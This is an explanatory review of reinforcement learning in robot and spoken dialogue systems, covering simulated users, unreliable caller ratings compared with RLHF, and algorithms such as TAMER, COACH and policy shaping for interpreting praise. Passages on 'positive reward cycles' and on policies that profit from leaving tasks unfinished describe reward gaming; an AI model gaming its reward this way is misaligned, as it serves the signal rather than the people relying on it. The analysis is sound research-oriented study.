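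Each customer in James's simulator starts with a randomly chosen drink to order and a fixed amount of patience. The customer walks in, tries to get the bartender's attention, and answers in symbols such as inform(drink=coke) instead of speech. Patience falls with every frame of waiting and rises when James politely asks the customer to wait. The customer leaves if it reaches zero. Part of this behaviour is governed by probabilities that the team based on recordings of customers in real bars.

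Two other teams built their simulated users from different data. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a small neural network trained on recordings of nursing students helping elderly people find things. The network predicts the elderly person's next action from what the helper has just said and done, and is correct about 78 per cent of the time. *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication* (She and Chai, 2017) used a simulated user built from a dataset of household commands and their correct action sequences, so that it could answer a robot's questions and judge whether the robot had carried out a command correctly.

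Simulation also removes the problem that RLHF is meant to solve. The program picks the drink, so it can check exactly whether the robot served the right one, and no person has to judge. In one set-up, the robot received 550 points for each satisfied customer, minus 2 for every frame of waiting and 1 for every frame of service.

The policy then becomes good at serving the simulated people, who may differ from real ones. Keizer, Foster and colleagues wrote two policies by hand, one that asks a second customer to wait and one that ignores them until the first has a drink. Which policy did better in simulation depended on the patience settings, which the team had chosen themselves. When they later compared the simulation with sessions involving real people, only 46 per cent of the states from the real sessions had come up in training. The gap was less serious than it might seem because many of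 the missing states were rare or required no action. Among states that occurred at least 20 times, over 70 per cent had come up in training.

Recordings of people contain few misunderstandings, because people who can see and hear each other well rarely have them. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues found no case in their recordings in which the elderly person thought the helper had the wrong object in mind. A robot will often cause such cases, so the team added artificial misunderstandings to the data, and during training they turned a quarter of the robot's correct understandings into wrong ones. This gives the robot practice at recovering from errors, but the designers chose the one-quarter rate themselves.

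### What five robots learned

In all of these robots, learning or planning covered only part of the behaviour:

| Robot | Learned | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Florence, nursing-home assistant | Nothing; software planned when to ask | Model of the user, rewards, keywords |
| James, bartender | Whom to deal with, and what to say or serve next | Rewards, possible actions, how to perform them |
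| Nao, quiz player | When to confirm, how to move between parts of the game | Quiz questions |
| She and Chai's household robot | When to ask which question, and what verbs mean | Question types, rewards, the facts that can describe a room |
| Baxter, two-armed helper | The next question or action | Ground rules, sentences, arm movements |

Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, wrote the POMDP for the robot Florence by hand, with 13 states and 20 actions, half of them questions. They computed the policy before any conversation took place, so Cuayáhuitl is generous in counting Florence among the robots that used reinforcement learning. The full model was too big to solve exactly, and even a reduced version with seven states took 729 seconds. They cut this to 0.7 seconds by replacing the full belief with its most likely state and its entropy,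 which measures how spread out the belief is, and used the same shortcut for the full model.

People spoke to Florence, a physical robot, through a microphone on its body that picked up a lot of noise. In one exchange, the recogniser returned "go it eight a hello". Florence asked where to go, the recogniser returned "the kitchen hello", and the robot drove to the kitchen. Three people tried both this policy and an MDP policy. Errors per request were lower with this policy than with the MDP policy for all three, at 0.1 against 0.55 for the first person, 0.1 against 0.83 for the second and 0.18 against 0.36 for the third, whose speech was recognised most accurately. The users also labelled each of the robot's actions as correct, OK or wrong, but only to evaluate the policies. Roy and colleagues call the test preliminary, and they found that the policy was overly cautious and asked too many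 checking questions. They suggested learning the rewards from users' actual satisfaction, which is close to what RLHF does.

James learned only from simulated customers. It then took spoken orders from 37 people, each accompanied to the bar by an experimenter. People reported getting their drink in 97 per cent of sessions with the learned policy and 79 per cent with a hand-written one. In the robot's logs, the difference in drinks served was smaller, 98.5 against 88 per cent, and not statistically significant. In *Evaluating a social multi-user interaction model using a Nao robot*, Keizer, Kastoris and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with 48 students and a Nao that handed over imaginary drinks. Perceived success was 75 per cent with the learned policy and 55 per cent with the hand-written one, and interactions with the learned policy were about 10 per cent shorter.

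Two experiments with different robots make the learned policy's advantage fairly convincing, but it may come from a simple flaw in the hand-written policy. When a customer hadn't ordered yet, the hand-written policy chose at random between asking for the order and waiting in silence, while the learned policy always asked. Keizer, Kastoris and colleagues suspect that the silence confused people. A programmer could easily have fixed this once somebody noticed it, so the experiments provide little evidence about how learning compares with careful design.

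The Nao quiz robot learned a dialogue strategy in a semi-Markov decision process, in which a single action, such as a whole sub-dialogue, can take several steps. According to Keizer, Foster and colleagues, Cuayáhuitl's group arranged these processes in a hierarchy, with one for each of the robot's tasks. Normally a process has to finish before control returns to the level above, but the group let the robot leave a process unfinished so that a player could change course in the middle of a question.

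The robot in She and Chai's work asked questions to learn what verbs mean. When it didn't know how to "boil the water", it asked for a demonstration, then asked which results mattered, such as whether the pot should end up on a heat pad. It stored the answer as the meaning of the verb, for use in later commands. The robot existed only in software, and the answers came from a simulated user.

To decide what to ask, the robot estimated Q as a weighted sum of features, Q(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) might include how unsure it was about which object "the pot" referred to. It adjusted the weights θ after every step, during the simulated conversation:

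θ ← θ + η × [r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)] × φ(s,a)

The bracket compares the robot's earlier estimate, Q(s,a), with the reward r it just received plus its estimate for the next step. If that sum is higher than the earlier estimate, the weights change to raise Q for similar situations, at a rate set by η. Unlike NJFun's method, this method doesn't need estimates of the transition probabilities. The robot gained 100 points for completing a task. It lost 1 point for a yes-or-no question if the answer was yes and usually 2 if it was no. It lost 6.5 points for an open question such as "Which is the cup?", because an earlier study had found that people ask yes-or-no questions about 6.5 times as often as open ones.

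She and Chai scored the robot from 0 to 1 on how closely the changes its planned actions would make to the room matched the correct ones. With moderately noisy sensors, a robot that learned from demonstrations alone scored 0.27, and one that also asked questions, using a policy learned by reinforcement learning, scored 0.43. A hand-written policy that asked about everything it could scored 0.40, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of questions. The learned policy asked 3.7 per command (3.1 in another passage of the paper), compared with 6.8 for the hand-written one.

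The fifth robot, a physical Baxter, helped people find a cup or ball in a drawer, in a cabinet or on a shelf. It recognized speech and pointing. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues first trained its policy to imitate the human helpers, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with the simulated user. The robot lost 1 point for every move and 50 for breaking a ground rule, such as checking a location before the user had mentioned one.

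Twelve healthy adults then completed 75 trials, and Baxter found the object in 96 per cent of them. The policy didn't change during the trials. It caused only 7 of the 46 responses that made no sense to the user, while most of the others resulted from misheard words, misread intentions or misread gestures. The team had earlier built a policy for the same task by hand, which had a success rate of 85.7 per cent with a different group of people. On the new recordings, however, the hand-built policy responded properly to 96.9 per cent of valid inputs and the learned one to 97.5 per cent, so the learned policy was hardly better at choosing what to do. Learning the policy saved the team from working it out by hand, which they would otherwise have to repeat for each new task.

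### Language models on both sides

These systems all chose from a short list of actions, but Alana, a chat system from Heriot-Watt University that has also run on robots, ranked complete replies. *Conversational LEAPs in HRI*, a set of slides by Lemon from around 2021, explains how people's remarks could train Alana's policy. "That's interesting" counted as positive and "that's stupid" as negative. Long conversations also counted as positive, whereas NJFun's successors were penalized for every turn. Each approach suits its purpose, but a robot that both chats and fetches cups would need to tell which kind of conversation it is in.

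By 2025, developers could use language models for both the system and the simulated user. The system's model can write its own questions. The simulated user's model is given a description of a person and a goal, such as someone in a hurry who wants the blue cup, and writes that person's side of the conversation. Developers no longer have to list the possible questions or everything a user might say.

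This arrangement can have the same weaknesses as James's simulated customers. Developers now describe the simulated user's patience in a prompt instead of setting it as a number, but it still has to match that of the people the robot will meet. The simulated user also produces clean text, so developers have to add misheard words and background noise, such as running taps, themselves.

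## How did dialogue systems handle unreliable user ratings, and how does that compare with RLHF?

NJFun's designers knew what every caller was looking for because they had assigned the tasks. A system in everyday use doesn't know this, so the obvious solution is to ask people whether they got what they wanted. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues tried this in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), with a telephone system that recommended restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. They recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks such as finding a pub that has a television and allows children, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. After each call, they pressed 1 on the phone if they believed they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system started with a random policy and adjusted it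 after each of 2,960 calls.

After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as they did with a policy trained on simulated users. But their reports didn't match what had happened in the calls:

| Policy | Task fully completed | Callers reported success | Incomplete tasks reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7% | 36.3% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 53.8% | 76.9% | 57% |
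| Trained on simulated users | 63.7% | 85.7% | 68% |

The ratings became less informative as the policies improved. Gašić and colleagues suggest that people easily notice failure when a system behaves erratically but tend to report success once it behaves sensibly. With the policy that learned from callers, about a third of reported successes came from incomplete tasks.

Not all of these reports were wrong, however. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller who has to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller gets the name and phone number, forgets about the address, says thank you and hangs up. The call fails by the objective measure, which compares it with the assigned task, but it succeeds by the subjective measure, the caller's own rating,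 and the system did do everything the caller asked.

Ratings are unreliable partly because people are paid to pursue invented goals, which they can forget. Someone who really wants the blue cup from a kitchen robot is unlikely to forget which cup they want, but other causes of unreliable ratings would remain. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) notes that paid callers worry that a bad rating will affect their payment, while real users may not want to be impolite and often hang up as soon as they have their information.

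### What a wrong rating does to learning

The Cambridge systems use a common reward scheme of +20 for a successful call and −1 for each turn. A failed call of eight turns should earn −8, but if the caller wrongly reports success, it earns +12, and the policy learns to repeat choices it should avoid.

The error rates in the table can be used to calculate the average reward for a call. With the policy that learned from callers, 57 per cent of incomplete calls were reported as successes, so an incomplete eight-turn call earns 0.57 × 12 − 0.43 × 8, or about 3.4 points. Callers reported success in 94 per cent of completed calls, so a completed call of the same length earns 0.94 × 12 − 0.06 × 8, or 10.8 points. The rating errors reduce the difference between completing the task and failing from 20 points to 7.4. A policy could therefore earn more by leaving the task unfinished if this saved eight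 turns.

Gašić and colleagues also used simulated users to compare the effects of wrong rewards and misheard words. Giving the system an inaccurate reward 30 per cent of the time did much more damage than errors in up to half of the user's input. This makes sense because a dialogue system can ask again when it mishears but has no similar way to check its reward.

### Predicting satisfaction and discarding doubtful ratings

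An older approach was to predict how satisfied people would be from things that developers can measure. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed this formula in 1997:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures success at the task, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the total number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Developers find the weights α and wᵢ by giving a group of users a satisfaction survey and fitting the formula to their answers with linear regression.

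The κ statistic measures success corrected for chance: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the proportion of details the system got right and P(E) is the proportion expected by chance. If a robot brings the right cup 70 per cent of the time, κ is 0.4 when it chooses between two equally popular cups and 0.6 when it chooses among four.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users of two train timetable systems. The fitted formula is 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs). One system is more successful at the task, but the other scores higher overall because its users spend far fewer utterances on repairs. The number of utterances drops out of the formula because it correlates almost perfectly with the number of repairs.

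A single careless rating has little effect on weights fitted to many users, and once developers have the weights, they can stop surveying users. But they still need to know what each user wanted to calculate κ. Walker and colleagues also warn that a formula fitted to one system may not suit another. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later experiments showed that PARADISE can predict ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users. That would be a drawback in a household where one person hates being asked questions and another doesn't mind.

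*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) used a simpler remedy. Callers again spoke to a restaurant system and rated the call by pressing a key, but the policy learned from a call only if the rating agreed with the objective measure. This left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. The long-term fluctuations of the 2011 experiment disappeared, and a policy trained on 1,000 calls succeeded in 96.8 per cent of test calls, compared with 93.5 per cent for one trained on 10,000 simulated dialogues. However, the filter only works when users are assigned tasks, so it couldn't be used for a kitchen robot whose users make their own requests.

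### Estimating success without asking

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, replaced the caller's rating with a neural network that predicts whether a call succeeded. They trained it on simulated dialogues, where the user's goal is known. For each turn, the network receives the user's most likely intention, the system's estimates of what the user wants, the system's action and the turn number, but not the goal itself.

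Simulated users make this possible because they mention everything they want. In their dialogues, the system completes the task exactly when it provides everything the user asked for, so the network learns to detect whether users got what they asked for. It should therefore classify the call in which the caller forgot the address as a success.

The team then had paid callers train policies by phone, and the policies learned after each call. Some used the network's output as their reward, while others learned only from calls where the caller's rating and the objective measure agreed. In 600 further calls without learning, callers reported success 89.5 per cent of the time with the first kind and 84.9 per cent with the second. This difference is less than two standard errors, so the safest conclusion is that the network did no worse. It also required fewer calls, since the agreement rule needed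 about 850 to yield 500 usable ones.

The network depends on the system's own understanding of the conversation. If a robot mishears "blue" as "red" and confidently brings the red cup, the record the network receives looks like a success unless the person objects.

Another option is to reward the quality of the conversation instead of its outcome. *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues) proposed using estimated user satisfaction as the reward, and *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) developed a better estimator. The training data were 200 calls to a bus information line, in which three experts had rated the interaction quality at every turn from 1 to 5. The median of their ratings is less erratic than a single caller's opinion. The reward is 5(q − 1) − N, where q is the estimated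 quality at the end of the dialogue and N is the number of turns. An eight-turn dialogue rated 3 gets 2 points, and an error of one step on the scale changes the reward by 5 points instead of 20.

The estimator uses signs of trouble that don't depend on the topic, such as failed speech recognition and repeated questions. Ultes could therefore train it on bus enquiries, then use it with simulated users to train policies for finding restaurants, hotels and laptops. On average across five domains, these policies completed about as many tasks as policies rewarded for actual success (82 against 83 per cent at the highest noise level). Their estimated quality was higher, at 2.97 against 2.78, but the same model supplied both the estimate and the reward.

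Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, estimated quality from the words of the conversation instead. In simulated bus enquiries with six details to settle, this raised task success from 81 to 97 per cent. But a restaurant policy trained with the same estimator succeeded only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary reward. Words can give an estimator more information than a count of repeated questions, but the estimator may also learn patterns specific to good conversations about buses.

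Developers can also do without ratings altogether. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) trained a reward model to distinguish conversations between people from the policy's own, and rewarded the policy at every turn for resembling the human ones. With one simulated user, this policy completed 86.5 per cent of tasks, against 59.1 per cent for the same learning algorithm with a hand-written reward. With a different simulated user, which often gave unreasonable responses, they completed 19.7 and 18.3 per cent.

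### Asking only when the answer would help

The 2016 system from Su and colleagues learns its reward model and its dialogue policy at the same time, from people, without a simulator or an assigned task. It does the following after each phone call:

1. **Summarise the call.** A neural network reads 74 features of every turn, in both directions, and averages the results into a list of 64 numbers, d. The team had trained this network on 8,565 earlier calls to compress a call and then reconstruct it, which requires no ratings. Calls that went similarly end up with similar numbers.
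2. **Predict whether it succeeded.** A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both a value and its own uncertainty, compares d with the calls that people have already rated. It returns a score with mean μ and variance v. The probability of success is Φ(μ / √(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.
3. **Decide whether to ask.** If the probability is between 15 and 85 per cent, the system asks the caller whether the call was successful. Otherwise it relies on its prediction. During the first 50 calls the range is wider, starting with a request after every call.
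4. **Learn.** The answer or the prediction determines whether the policy earns the 20 points. If the caller answered, the answer also updates the reward model.

The variance, v, affects whether the system asks in the third step. Suppose μ is 1.5. If the system already has ratings for many similar calls and v is 0.5, the probability of success is 89 per cent and it doesn't ask. If the call was unusual and v is 3, the probability is only 77 per cent, so it asks.

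To judge how similar two calls are, the Gaussian process uses this function:

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term is large for similar calls, so a rating of one call also affects predictions about others like it. The last term is the noise model, which applies only when a call is paired with itself. It allows two nearly identical calls to receive opposite ratings, so a single careless rating can't dominate the predictions for every similar call. The system estimates p, l and the noise level σₙ from the ratings. But when a caller does give a rating, the system uses it directly as the policy's reward for that call, so the noise model doesn't protect that reward from a careless answer.

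Su and colleagues compared this system with three others, using paid callers to train three policies for each. In the first 500 calls, this system used about 150 ratings per policy, while a system that learned directly from callers' ratings used all 500. Between calls 400 and 500, callers reported success 91.7 per cent of the time with this system and 90.7 per cent with the direct-learning one, which is no real difference. Between calls 500 and 850, the figures were 90.9 and 87.1 per cent, a statistically significant difference. By then this system had almost stopped asking for ratings, as its three policies made only 454 requests in total over 850 calls each.

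At ten ratings a day, a household could supply 150 in about two weeks. The experiment shows how many ratings the system needed, but it doesn't show how people feel about being asked less often. Callers must have rated even the calls where the system didn't ask, because the team compared the system's predictions with callers' ratings for those calls too.

That comparison also showed that the system often missed failures. Among the 2,096 calls where it relied on its own prediction, callers rated 204 as failures, but the system correctly classified only 52 per cent of these. It never classified a success as a failure. For each of the other failures, almost 100 calls, the policy wrongly received 20 points. Su and colleagues attribute this to the growing imbalance in the ratings, as a system that mostly succeeds has few failures to learn from. The problem is hard to correct when the system asks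 for ratings only when uncertain, because it doesn't ask about failures that it confidently classifies as successes. A robot designer could reduce the problem by having the robot also ask about a few randomly chosen episodes, though some of these questions would be unnecessary.

### Learning from a teacher's reply

All these methods reduce a conversation to one number, even if the person has explained what went wrong. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) used the explanation as well. A program answered typed questions about films, and a teacher responded in writing. For example, when the program named a person as the genre of a film, one teacher pointed out that the question had asked for a genre.

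Li and colleagues compared two ways to learn from this. Reward-based imitation trains the program to repeat answers that earned a reward and ignores the rest. Forward prediction, from Weston's *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016), needs no reward. The program receives the question and its own answer, and learns to predict the teacher's reply. To predict whether the teacher will write "Correct!" or "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton", it has to work out which answer fits the question, and learning to do this improves the part of the network that also chooses answers.

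For the experiment with people, the team first trained the program on 1,000 questions with known answers. It then answered 10,000 more, and paid workers replied to each answer in their own words. Training took place afterwards on the whole collection. The accuracy on about 8,000 new questions was as follows:

| Method | No rewards for the 10,000 answers | Rewards for all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
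| Reward-based imitation | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.1% |

Both methods did better with written replies and no new rewards than imitation did with a complete set of rewards. Adding rewards to the replies made little difference. This supports the idea that converting "No, the blue one" into a reward of minus one loses information. But the teachers could see the correct answers, and each reply responded to a single answer. A person in a kitchen may say "no" while the robot is doing several things at once.

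Forward prediction also became unstable in simulation when training alternated with collecting new replies. In one task about short stories, accuracy reached 100 per cent in the third round, fell to 30 per cent in the fourth, recovered in the fifth, and then collapsed again. Once the program answered nearly everything correctly, it received almost no negative replies and learned to predict the same response every time. The 2016 telephone system had a similar imbalance. Giving equal weight to different kinds of reply kept accuracy at about 97 per cent.

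### Comparison with RLHF

The two traditions differ in more than the signal they use:

| | Learning in dialogue systems | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Success or failure of a whole conversation; sometimes a quality rating or a written reply | Usually which of two outputs is better |
| Who gives it | Mostly the user; sometimes experts or a simulator | Mostly raters outside the conversation |
| When | Usually at the end of each conversation, with learning before the next | In batches, with learning afterwards |
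| Number of judgements | About 150 to 3,000 ratings by phone; 10,000 written replies | A few hundred comparisons for one robot task; 5.1 million marks in DeepMind's simulated house |
| Handling of noise | Discard contradictory ratings, estimate success, or model the noise | Treat disagreement as chance and learn from many judgements; limit drift from the starting model |
| Range of behaviour | 11 to 20 types of action in the Cambridge phone systems | Any text or movement that the model can produce |

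A policy that only chooses between asking, confirming and a few other actions can learn from a few hundred conversations, and it has few ways to exploit errors in its reward. A language model or a VLA model has far more ways to do this, which is why RLHF needs the drift penalty. A robot designer can't expect 150 ratings to train a whole VLA model, but they might be enough to teach a robot when to ask "Which one?" if the rest of its behaviour is already good.

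Comparisons also deal better with raters who are consistently too generous. Callers who report success too readily raise the ratings of bad conversations, and a noise term doesn't correct this because it models random error, not consistent bias. If a rater instead compares two answers and is equally generous to both, the generosity cancels out, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Su, Gašić and Young agree that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, but consider ranking pairs of dialogues too costly on a large scale.

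The Bradley–Terry model handles careless mistakes poorly. In the model, errors are common when two answers are about equally good and very rare when one is much better. If the rewards differ by 5, people should choose the worse answer less than once in 100 comparisons. A tired rater who clicks at random will choose it much more often, and each of these mistakes has a large effect on the reward model. RLHF developers can show the same pair to several people and use the majority choice, but in a conversation, usually only one person can say whether the robot brought the right cup.

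A robot designer could combine the two approaches. Before the robot arrives, the designer could use outside raters' comparisons to teach it things most people agree on, such as not spilling the tea. After that, the robot could use an uncertainty rule like the one in the 2016 system to choose when to ask its owner about personal preferences. The reward model would have to treat the owner's answers differently from the outside raters' answers, or a few dozen remarks about the blue cup would have little effect among thousands of earlier judgements.

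## What do people mean when they say "good" or "no" to a learning robot?

Callers who press 1 or 0 after a phone call are answering a question about the whole call. Someone who says "good" while a robot is at work isn't answering any question, so the designer of the learning algorithm has to decide what the word refers to. Suppose the kitchen robot nearly always brings the red cup when its owner wants the blue one. One morning it brings a blue bowl instead, and the owner says "good". Researchers have built algorithms on four readings of such a remark:

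| Reading | What "good" means here | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The robot has earned a point, which counts towards its total | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Value of the action | Bringing the bowl is worth 1 in this situation | TAMER |
| Comparison with habit | The bowl is better than what the robot usually brings | COACH |
| Label | The bowl is probably the right thing to bring | Policy shaping |

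The comparison seems right for this owner, who still wants a cup. If the robot treats the remark as a label, it may keep bringing bowls.

### Praise as reward

The simplest method turns "good" into +1 and "no" into −1 and treats the number like any other reward. If the robot already has a reward function, the method adds the number to that function's reward. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call this reward shaping. The robot then tries to collect as much praise as possible over time, which isn't the same as finishing the task.

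Suppose the robot is one step away from its owner, holding the right cup, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The owner says "good" whenever the robot comes closer and nothing when it moves away. Each "good" counts as a reward of 1. Handing over the cup also earns 1 and ends the episode. But the robot could step back, come closer again, and repeat this forever. That earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, so the best policy under this reward never delivers the cup. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that earlier research often found such "positive reward cycles" when algorithms treated human feedback as reward.

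The owner could prevent the circling by answering every step back with a "no" worth −0.71 or lower. A discount factor below about 0.62 would also prevent it, but would make the robot neglect anything more than a few steps away. The first remedy works only if people criticize a robot about as readily as they praise it.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants gave feedback on a scale from −1 to 1 by dragging the mouse up for positive and down for negative. Sophie learned during the session by Q-learning, which treated the feedback as ordinary reward. All but one participant succeeded.

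On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive. Most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so the robot's performance doesn't explain the bias. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped giving negative feedback because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the circling robot in the kitchen would still earn 1.71, compared with 1 for handing over the cup.

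Participants could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm couldn't interpret such hints and credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. If Sophie had just put the eggs in the wrong place, a "good" meant to draw attention to the bowl would reinforce that mistake. Many participants noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it.

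Broekens concludes in *Robot Learning from Feedback* that a robot can't simply treat human feedback as reward, and that a hint about the future should influence which action the robot chooses next. Thomaz and Breazeal pursued this idea by treating guidance as a separate kind of message that limits the actions the robot considers.

The participants had more experience with machine learning than most people, and they earned more money if Sophie did well. They also couldn't use words, which may have led some of them to use rewards as instructions, such as praising the bowl because they couldn't say "get the bowl."

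### Praise as the value of an action

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, prevents circling because it doesn't add up praise over time. It learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the feedback a person would give for action a in situation s. In its simplest form, the update is

Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α[h − Ĥ(s,a)]

where h is the feedback and α sets how far the prediction moves towards it. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores any praise it might collect later. In the circling example, it predicts 1 for handing over the cup and 0 for stepping back, so it hands over the cup.

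TAMER works if the person giving feedback has already considered what an action will lead to. Someone who praises a graceful movement that ends with the cup out of reach will teach the robot to make that movement, because TAMER has no other source of information about the outcome.

Knox and Stone (2010) demonstrated TAMER on Tetris in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, with people giving feedback by keyboard during play. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* described using TAMER on a physical robot called Nexi, which live trainers taught with buttons for approval and disapproval.

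TAMER can also unlearn a behaviour because of praise. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had added the earlier presses into a high value for staying, and the single press pulled that value below the value for driving. Similarly, "Yes, brilliant, perfect!" on Monday and a plain "good" on Tuesday could make a robot less likely to repeat what it did on both days.

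### Praise as a comparison with habit

TAMER assumes that a person's feedback on an action doesn't depend on how the robot usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers rated the dog from −50 to 50 with a slider that ranged from punishments, such as a mild electric shock, to praise and treats.

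The dog didn't learn, because a program controlled all its movements. In the first two episodes, some workers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and some saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, but workers' feedback on its first step depended on how their dog had behaved earlier. Workers who had seen the bad dog praised the step, giving it 9.8 on average, while those who had seen the alright or good dog criticised it, with averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

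MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking an action and then following the robot's present policy, and V(s) is the average value of the policy's actions in that situation. Suppose the blue cup is worth 1 to the robot's owner, the blue bowl 0.5 and the red cup 0. If the robot almost always brings the red cup, V is close to 0 and the bowl has an advantage of 0.5, so it deserves praise. Once the robot almost always brings the blue cup, V is close to 1 and the bowl has an advantage of −0.5. The blue cup's advantage falls to about 0, which would explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less feedback as learning progressed, although fatigue could explain it too. In Sophie's Kitchen, though, people gave feedback more often over the first three quarters of training, as they realised that it was working.

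The dog experiment fits the advantage function only roughly. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of about 0, but the workers gave this behaviour the lowest average feedback of all. They had seen examples of good behaviour before training, so they may have compared the dog with that standard as well as with its own habits. The experiment shows that a dog's habits affect the feedback people give, but not that people calculate anything like an advantage.

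COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the feedback f directly to adjust the parameters θ of the policy:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Positive feedback moves the parameters along the gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), which makes the chosen action more likely, and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. The robot doesn't need to estimate any values, because the person has already made the comparison.

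Suppose the robot chooses between a red cup and a blue one, with one adjustable preference for each, and at first picks them equally often. With α at 1, a "no" to the red cup raises the probability of blue from 50 to 73 per cent. If the robot then brings the blue cup and hears "good", the probability rises to 82 per cent. If the robot had instead started out choosing red 99 per cent of the time, the same "no" would lower the probability of red only to 98.98 per cent, because the gradient is tiny for an action that is almost certain.

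In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) predicted this difficulty but didn't test it. In their method, feedback directly changes the preference for an action, which in this example would lower the 99 per cent to about 97. MacGlashan and colleagues also used this kind of direct update on their TurtleBot.

A trainer taught a TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller, and the robot learned while it moved. COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and deliberately used the strategies COACH was designed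 for.

### Praise as a label, and the meaning of silence

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013 and tested on games such as Pac-Man, treats each "good" or "no" as a fallible label that marks an action as right or wrong. Suppose a person's labels are correct with probability C, and the robot starts with no opinion about an action. After hearing Δ more "good"s than "no"s, the probability that the action is right is

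P(right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

If C is 0.8, one "good" gives a probability of 80 per cent, and two give 94 per cent. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The robot can combine this probability with what it has learned from other rewards. Because the labels never enter the reward function, they can't create a circling problem. Najar and colleagues report that policy shaping has generally performed better than reward shaping.

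Policy shaping shares TAMER's assumption that feedback doesn't depend on how the robot usually behaves. If the owner praises the blue bowl as an improvement in the first week and rejects it in the second, the two labels cancel out, leaving the robot undecided about the bowl even though the owner's wishes never changed.

People don't comment on most of a robot's small movements, so how the robot interprets silence also matters. If feedback is treated as reward, silence counts as 0, which is worse than praise and better than blame. COACH doesn't change the policy when the person is silent. But silence may carry information if people have regular habits. For example, one teacher might praise good work and ignore mistakes, while another complains about mistakes and says nothing about good work.

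Loftin and colleagues used this in strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), where trainers gave feedback by pressing buttons. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL models how often a trainer gives explicit praise or blame, and can learn these rates. Suppose an owner praises 70 per cent of correct actions, objects to 20 per cent of wrong ones, and otherwise says nothing. Silence then follows 30 per cent of correct actions and 80 per cent of wrong ones. If the robot started with a 50 per cent probability that an action was right, silence lowers it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or 27 per cent. If the owner instead praises 20 per cent of correct actions and objects to 70 per cent of wrong ones, silence raises it to 73 per cent.

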